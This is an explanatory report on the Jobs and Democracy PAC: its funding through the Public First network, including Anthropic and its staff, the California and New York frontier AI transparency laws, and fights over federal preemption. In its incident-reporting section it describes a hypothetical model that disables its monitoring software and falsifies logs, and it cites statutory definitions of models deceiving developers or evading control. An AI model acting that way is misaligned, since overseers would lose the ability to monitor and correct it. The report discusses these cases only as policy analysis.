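# The Jobs and Democracy PAC's positions on AI safeguards and federal preemption of state AI laws

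## What the Jobs and Democracy PAC is and who speaks for it

The Jobs and Democracy PAC is an American super PAC that spends money to elect Democrats who favor binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The PAC belongs to a network that two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded in late 2025. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, leads the network. Its tax status allows it to lobby, commission polls, advertise on public issues and do some election work without publicly naming its donors.

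A super PAC has to name its donors in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But when a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the report names only the nonprofit, not its donors. Critics call this dark money. The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), dates the growth of such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

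### The network and its rival

Carson and Stewart were responding to Leading the Future. That group, the first big AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the company's investors (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single national AI law that overrides state laws. According to Gage, its backers believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

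Three months later Carson and Stewart announced a counterweight. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, quoting The Hill, describes the original plan as one super PAC for each party, a nonprofit called Public First, and a goal of $50 million. The nonprofit is now called Public First Action, and "Public First" is the name of a third super PAC, registered in December 2025, which may back candidates of either party. Journalists also use "Public First" for the whole network. Carson leads the Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads its Republican counterpart, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in an online tracker of political spending.

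Besides passing money along, the nonprofit makes public statements and advertises in its own name. In February 2026 it called on candidates to state their positions on AI, as Axios reported in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a project that features four Republican members of Congress and began with more than $7 million of advertising. The FEC's profile of *Public First Action Inc* classes it as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote. The super PACs can go further and tell people whom to vote for. The ban on coordination applies to candidates and parties, so the nonprofit and its super PACs may plan together.

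### Four terms in the quarrel over state laws

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also specify how much state law it intends to displace. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is a national standard that bars states from requiring more. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not federal rules replace them.

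To illustrate the difference, suppose one state requires AI companies to report a serious accident within three days, a neighboring state has no rule, and Congress then acts.

| What Congress passes | Deadline in the state with the three-day rule | Deadline next door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 days | None |
| A floor of ten days | 3 days | 10 days |
| A ceiling of ten days | 10 days | 10 days |
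| A moratorium with no federal rule | None while it lasts | None |

If Congress paired the moratorium with a ten-day federal rule, companies would face the same deadlines as under the ceiling until the moratorium expired. The moratorium before the Senate in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, quoted in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, objected that it offered consumers no new protections.

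A politician who calls for "a federal standard" could therefore mean a floor or a ceiling, which are nearly opposite policies for a state with strict laws. Public First Action, an opponent of Leading the Future, continues to allege that the group uses the phrase in public while fighting all regulation in private. No one disputes that the group publicly favors federal over state regulation. Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that its offshoot, Build American AI, would run ads promoting that position.

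### The PAC's money

The Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by September 30, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which a publication on AI politics compiles from FEC records. Public First Action supplied $15.4 million of this, or about 74 percent, and the Public First super PAC another $4.05 million, or about 20 percent. Gifts that people made directly to the PAC hardly register. The largest was $100,000 from Jan Leike, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. (The donors on the tracker's list add up to roughly $19.7 million. Some of the missing million may be refunds from vendors, which also count as receipts; the PAC has told the FEC about one refunded purchase of digital advertising.)

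By the same date the PAC had spent $20.07 million and had $670,390 left. By December 1 it had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures, which urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate without that candidate's involvement. Most of that went to support one candidate in a New York primary. This figure is more recent than the others because committees must report such spending within a day or two when an election is near, but name their donors in periodic reports. The reports covering the general election were due on December 3. Gage puts the spending of all AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, so the PAC accounts for about a quarter of the total.

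The Public First super PAC, by contrast, collected donations and passed them on. It raised $4.91 million by the end of September and, according to Transformer, made no independent expenditures. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April through June, shows that five people gave the super PAC $2.4 million between June 8 and June 11, and that it sent $2 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 12.

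### Is it "Anthropic's PAC"?

Four of those five people worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which is one reason critics treat the network as the company's political arm. The larger reason is that Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on July 21. According to the July post, both donations are for public education and policy work only, and Public First Action may not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The February post did not mention this restriction, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* described it before the second gift.

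Citation Needed calls the network "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic" and adds that critics see the company as pushing policies that would benefit its business. The Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small group that has given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups to elect sympathetic candidates.

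Citation Needed's word "chiefly" is hard to reconcile with the network's own figures. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, or about a quarter of the total (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If the July gift was in addition to that total, Anthropic's share rose to roughly 40 percent, though any later gifts from others would lower it. The $80 million is the group's own number, and no public filing breaks it down by donor. Citation Needed's wording fits the disclosed money much better, because Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly named donor.

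The employees' gifts are well documented. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million on May 4, according to a July filing reported by Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Five colleagues gave between $5,000 and just under $1 million each, bringing the total from Anthropic staff that quarter to $3.15 million of the $3.41 million the super PAC took in. All six gave in their own names, and the company's terms do not bind them.

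Based on the filing, at least $2.6 million from Anthropic employees reached the Jobs and Democracy PAC through Public First during the quarter. Public First sent the PAC $3.3 million in that period. Public First had started the quarter with about $446,000, and donors from outside Anthropic had added about $250,000 by the date of the last transfer. Even if all of that went to the PAC, the rest of the $3.3 million must have come from Anthropic employees. Leike's direct gift brings the total to at least $2.7 million, or about 13 percent of what the PAC had raised by the end of September.

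Nobody can do the same for the $15.4 million from Public First Action. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, and the public does not know who they are. Some could be Anthropic employees giving privately, or people with no tie to the company. Transformer raised this problem when the nonprofit had given only $5.5 million to super PACs, and found it ironic in a group that puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its list of AI issues. It pointed out that Leading the Future discloses all the donors to its super PAC, though not those to Build American AI. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard," and it is common.

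The terms of Anthropic's gift keep the company's money out of election spending, but they can't stop the gift from freeing up other money for it. If Anthropic's money pays for polling, staff and issue advertising, Public First Action can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. No filing shows whether this happened, because that depends on what the nonprofit would have done without Anthropic.

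Calling the Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic's PAC" goes further than anyone can show. The records show that Anthropic's chief executive and several of his colleagues personally paid for a noticeable part of the PAC's campaigning, but the donors behind most of its money have not been publicly named.

### Whose position is it?

The Jobs and Democracy PAC publishes no detailed platform and appears to have no website of its own. Most of what it has put on record under its own name consists of financial disclosures. In a notice of April 24, 2026, for example, the Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying one firm $18,000 to produce an advertisement and $57,720 to place it online in support of Brian Poindexter, a candidate for Congress in Ohio. The notice contains nothing about AI policy.

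The Jobs and Democracy PAC's longest public statement may be its August 5 letter to the FEC, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026). The agency had asked about late spending notices and amounts that did not match. The treasurer, Jorge Badillo, replied that the committee had tightened its procedures. He blamed the FEC's filing software for leaving one expenditure off the expected schedule and for keeping a refunded purchase on it. The sums in such reports are therefore broadly reliable, with small discrepancies in the details.

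The PAC's positions therefore have to be inferred from the network's statements, the PAC's advertisements and its choice of candidates. The network's statements are reasonable evidence because Carson leads the PAC and co-founded the nonprofit that provides three quarters of its money, but they are not the PAC's own words. For example, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes the network, Public First, calling the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

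Carson's statements need particular care because he speaks in several capacities. He is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a separate advocacy group, and in that role he promoted the petition in the group's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption*. Politico reported on November 13 that he was likely to run for president, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). Any promises he made as a candidate would be his own. Stewart became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, a month before the network's launch, as the institute announced in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025).

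Donors are even further removed from the PAC. In its July post, Anthropic described its own policy framework, arguing that transparency is no longer enough and that governments should ultimately have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Public First Action accepted Anthropic's money, but that does not make this proposal a demand of the nonprofit, let alone of the PAC.

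It is safest to attribute to the PAC only its filings, its advertisements and its choice of candidates to back. Policy statements should be attributed to Public First Action, or to Carson in whichever role he made them, and donors' wishes to the donors. The distinction matters only when they ask for different things, and they largely agree on making AI companies disclose more.

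## The safeguards it supports: transparency, incident reporting and child protection

The most specific list of what the network wants comes from a donor. When Anthropic announced its first gift in February 2026, it named four priorities and wrote that Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared them:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier AI companies manage risks
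- a federal framework for AI, with opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals
- targeted regulation of the nearest-term high risks, meaning AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* gave much the same list on the day of the gift.

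Despite its name, the Jobs and Democracy PAC has no visible jobs policy, and jobs are not on the list of safeguards it supports. Anthropic's post mentions "promoting job growth" among the aims of good policy, and Stewart, the network's Republican co-founder, said in a June press release quoted by Axios that defending American workers is not a partisan issue. But defending workers could mean funding retraining, taxing automation or doing very little, and the network does not appear to have said which it means.

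The PAC's spending suggests a focus on transparency instead. According to Transformer, $15.03 million of the PAC's independent expenditures, or 81 percent, supported Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's transparency law. This shows what kind of politician the PAC wants in Congress, but it is weaker evidence of what the PAC told Democratic voters, since an ad for Bores need not be about the law.

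### What "transparency" requires

Two state laws give the word a specific meaning. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Long passages of the final texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, are identical.

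Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

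Those duties concern catastrophic risks, which both laws define narrowly as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. The network's first priority therefore also covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are its fourth priority.

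A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework also covers models the company uses only in-house. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

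Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

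Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law sets a safety standard that models must meet. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. New York's wording is slightly tighter because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one.

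### Which incidents, and how fast

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers four events:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

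Only the fourth type of incident can happen without harm to anyone. Stealing a model's weights would not alone trigger a report in either state, however powerful the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
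| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the act |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

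In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and they apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident also breaks the law but faces no fine under either act.

California's whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Employees in other roles are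 covered only by California's general whistleblower law.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, and the two bills were then quite different. According to the timeline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The act will take effect in its rewritten form.

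Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that aligning the two states' laws could also make compliance easier for companies operating in both.

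The bill that legislators passed, S. 6953-B, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewrite removed that ban and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorized access to model weights, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, among the events that could qualify under the earlier bill if they suggested a danger of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

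The original act covered developers based on their computing spending, with a threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the revenue test that replaced it, a laboratory that spends several hundred million dollars on training but sells almost nothing escapes the heavier duties. This is odd for a law about dangerous models, because a model's dangers do not depend on its developer's sales.

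MultiState also lists third-party audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines among the provisions that were dropped. But it compares against "earlier drafts and the initial proposal", so some of these may have been removed before the bill reached Hochul.

Despite concessions to industry, New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. New York will also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years, naming its major owners, and to pay a share of the new office's costs. The office may add further reporting requirements by regulation, which no California agency can do under SB 53.

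### One incident in two states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a company with $2 billion in revenue discovers that its newest model, while doing routine programming inside the company, has been switching off the software that monitors it and falsifying the logs. Nobody has been hurt, but the engineers agree that a catastrophe is now materially more likely. This is the fourth kind of critical safety incident.

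The company must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by January 19. Each report gives the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use. If the engineers saw an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by Tuesday morning.

After reporting the incident, the company may keep running the model, training it and selling it to customers. It does not have to announce the incident, and both states exempt the report from their public records laws. Neither office can use these acts to order the model shut down.

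The company may not lie about the risk, and its next periodic summary to each state must cover any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The strongest constraint is the company's own framework. If the company has promised there to suspend any model that evades monitoring, failing to do so would be a violation in both states. A company that had promised only to "review the situation" would not be in violation, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

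### Child protection is a separate matter

Neither statute is a child-safety law. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager to self-harm, its maker would ordinarily not have to report it, because the case involves neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control as the statutes use those terms.

The network has taken up child protection mainly in advertising for Republicans. In February 2026 it ran an ad praising Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on children's online safety. Central to that work is the Kids Online Safety Act, which she sponsors with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to protect children from harms such as predators. A Senate committee passed it by voice vote that summer, according to her office's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety*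 (2026). The bill mostly covers social media and similar services, not how companies train or test AI models.

The Washington Examiner reported that the network's July campaign for Republicans who back AI guardrails featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. There is less evidence of what the network wants from Democrats. Child protection is not among the four priorities, and the network does not appear to have named any chatbot bill that it wants Democrats to support. One February ad in northern New Jersey addressed harm from AI in general, warning that Congress could leave residents vulnerable to it. The ad opened with AI-generated women smiling on social media, according to the New York Times story excerpted by Currier (2026) in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*.

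A legislator could vote for the Kids Online Safety Act and against anything like SB 53, or the reverse, without being inconsistent. So a candidate who claims to support "AI safeguards" has said little unless they specify which ones.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that governments do not yet know what to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting a valuable technology. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and fines for breaking those frameworks make voluntary promises binding.

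SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California does not have to publish its first anonymized annual summary of the incidents developers reported until January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is not due until 2028. A $1 million penalty is also small for any company large enough to face it, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

In July 2026, Anthropic called for going beyond transparency because models were improving so quickly. It cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and to slow or block dangerous releases. Developers would have to test models that pose catastrophic risk, submit them to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

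This goes well beyond both statutes. A company can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing weak precautions. New York will bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but this is a paperwork requirement, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York dropped the deployment ban that came closest to a power to block deployment, and even under that ban, developers would have been the first to judge the risk.

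Neither Public First Action nor the PAC appears to have adopted Anthropic's proposal. In a June press statement, three weeks before Anthropic's post, Carson referred to "AI safeguards" and "AI safety" but didn't mention independent evaluation or a power to block. The network may well come to support both, since nothing in its four priorities rules them out. For now, its documented position is the February list, which lists transparency first.

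### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often through rules that rivals find harder to meet. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, arguing that the company was using fear to promote state rules that hurt startups. The critics mentioned in Citation Needed have a similar suspicion about the company's funding of the network.

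Anthropic replied in February that such policies mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

The thresholds support Anthropic's side of the argument about startups. A company that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no duties under either act. A company above that line with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, and in California it must not retaliate against whistleblowers, but it does not need a framework. Anthropic is far above both thresholds and has all the duties. A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which are advocacy groups, not companies.

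The exemption for small companies has weaknesses, however. The operation count includes the original training and later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapts someone else's very large model could arguably count as a frontier developer, though only with the lighter duties. The compute threshold is also fixed, so it will cover more companies as training runs grow. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but the legislature would have to enact them. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too.

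A subtler form of the charge concerns Anthropic's large rivals. Both legislatures found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A law that makes this practice compulsory burdens least the companies that were already doing it well, and Anthropic says it has long argued for such openness. This gives those companies a real but modest advantage. Any rule that brings laggards up to the level of the leaders would do the same, so the advantage alone can't distinguish capture from ordinary regulation.

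The charge would be stronger against a system that required testing and let the government block releases. Evaluations could be expensive, delays could cause a company to lose its lead, and established developers would probably have the most influence over the passing standard. Whether such a system protected incumbents would depend on its thresholds and on who controlled the evaluators. Anthropic has asked for such a system, but the network has not published its own version.

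## When federal law should override state AI laws

According to Anthropic, the network opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, speaking as head of Public First Action, later said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that if Washington produces a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." So in principle the network would give up some state laws for a good enough federal one.

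The Jobs and Democracy PAC and Leading the Future can both imagine a federal law that displaces state ones, but they disagree about how much protection Congress must provide in exchange. Josh Vlasto, Leading the Future's co-leader, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" but denied that it opposes state laws, pointing to its support for the final RAISE Act. The group also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the act.

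### The argument and its premises

Carson argues roughly that Congress has enacted no adequate rules for frontier AI and that most existing binding rules are state laws, so removing those laws first would leave a gap. He concludes that federal protection must come before preemption or together with it.

Congress's inaction is hard to dispute. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterms was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs. The executive branch did more. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a separate group that Carson also leads, the Trump administration in June effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Those interventions were discretionary,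 and no statute obliges the administration to repeat them.

Supporters of preemption reply that general law would still apply. Independent Women (2026) made this point in a coalition letter asking Congress for temporary preemption, which it said would give legislators room to write a national framework. General law covers fraud and defective products, but unlike SB 53, it does not require a developer to tell the government when it has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt.

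The claim about state laws also holds up, though it is awkward for the network, because the weaker those laws are, the less Congress has to do to improve on them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but ARI itself writes that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. States have gone much further on other harms. Public Citizen told a House subcommittee that two-thirds of them had banned AI-generated deepfake pornography.

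A moratorium that blocked state AI laws without replacing them would leave a gap. Some companies would keep publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. When a bill replaces state laws with federal ones, whether it leaves a gap depends on its dates and definitions.

If the premises are right, they show that a federal law should come before preemption, but not how strong that law must be or why states should lose the power to go further. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, started from similar premises and concluded that Congress should set strong minimum standards and let states exceed them.

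### The case for one national rule

President Trump's December 2025 executive order criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" as especially hard on startups. Frontier developers so far face a few very similar state laws, since New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same four measures recurring in American and foreign legislation: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, a proposal that Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism". Codifying those laws would be difficult if they contradicted one another.

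California's and New York's laws differ mostly in degree. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. But other states may not follow them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois added mandatory third-party audits, which California and New York don't require.

Colorado offers better evidence of friction. In 2024 it passed an AI Act requiring developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block it, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. In May legislators replaced it with a narrower law. Companies had spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect in their original form. But the act addressed discrimination, so a federal law confined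 to catastrophic risks from frontier AI would not have prevented any of this. The episode supports a much wider override than Carson's groups have shown any sign of accepting.

The complaint about small firms also applies to some state laws more than others. Independent Women warned in its letter of higher barriers to entry and fewer challengers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small companies from their heavier duties. The objection is stronger against a law like California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data.

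On competition with China, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American AI while rivals marshal their resources. He and Adam Thierer made the same case in Lawfare. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a rebuttal on the New York State Senate's website, accuses them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the costs of having none. SB 53 requires no approval before release, so it seems unlikely to delay American laboratories much. A federal agency with the power to block models could delay them far more. Competition with China is therefore a reason to keep rules light at every level of government, not a reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

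The most difficult objection for defenders of state laws is that AI crosses state lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has generally preempted state technology laws for three purposes: to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop outlier states from effectively governing everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Convergence between state laws addresses only fragmentation. Developers will rarely train separate models for California and Ohio, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. A federal ceiling would solve this problem, while a floor would still let states set stricter rules. ARI partly accepts this objection and would let federal law displace state law on catastrophic risks with a clear link to national security, such as cyberattacks, biological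 weapons and loss of control, if the federal law is strong enough.

### Two failed attempts and an executive order

In Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, House Republicans made the first big proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems (Hung, 2026). The House version would have stopped California and New York from enforcing frontier laws until 2035, and no federal rules would have replaced them. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on July 1, 2025, before Carson and Stewart had founded the network.

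Republicans tried again that November to preempt enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. The proposal was in substance another moratorium, and it would have stopped SB 53 just weeks before its start date.

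Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order could not impose a moratorium, a floor or a ceiling, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and any condition on funding needs a basis in a law Congress has passed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

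The network does not appear to have published a detailed response to either the November attempt or the order. Neither met its condition for preemption, since neither offered a federal safeguard in return.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of an exchange when they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Development" included everything a developer does or directs before deployment.

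The draft would have temporarily barred states from setting stricter rules than its own in the areas it covered. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, turning their main requirements into national ones that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would have preempted AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law without making their requirements national. Laws on the use of AI and ordinary product liability claims would have survived.

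Carson, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* predicted that the industry would use the broad wording in court against state laws that the sponsors never meant to touch. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. Both may be right, since companies might still challenge laws that the sponsors meant to leave alone.

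Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It expressly exempts state laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

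Section 9 is a hard case for the network. It would leave state laws on children and chatbots in place but override those requiring transparency from frontier developers, which is the network's first priority. Whether the network should object depends on whether the federal replacement is better than the state laws it displaces.

The federal proposal is stronger than state law in several ways. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which neither California nor New York requires. The 72-hour deadline would apply nationwide, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private inspectors, known as independent verification organizations, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45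 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The bill's weak point is that it would override state frontier rules before several of its own safeguards took effect. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, it would override the state rules that day, but the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would not need to publish frameworks until March 1, 2028. Inspections would begin a year after the department licensed its first suitable inspector. A developer that discovered a theft of model weights in April 2027 might have no federal office to report it to, although it would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the theft put lives at immediate risk.

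The state and federal size thresholds also leave a gap. California requires a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because it reserves that duty for companies that have spent at least $1 billion. Yet Section 9, which protects developers of every size, would stop California from requiring the framework. Conversely, a laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending is exempt from the states' heavier duties but would be subject to the federal ones.

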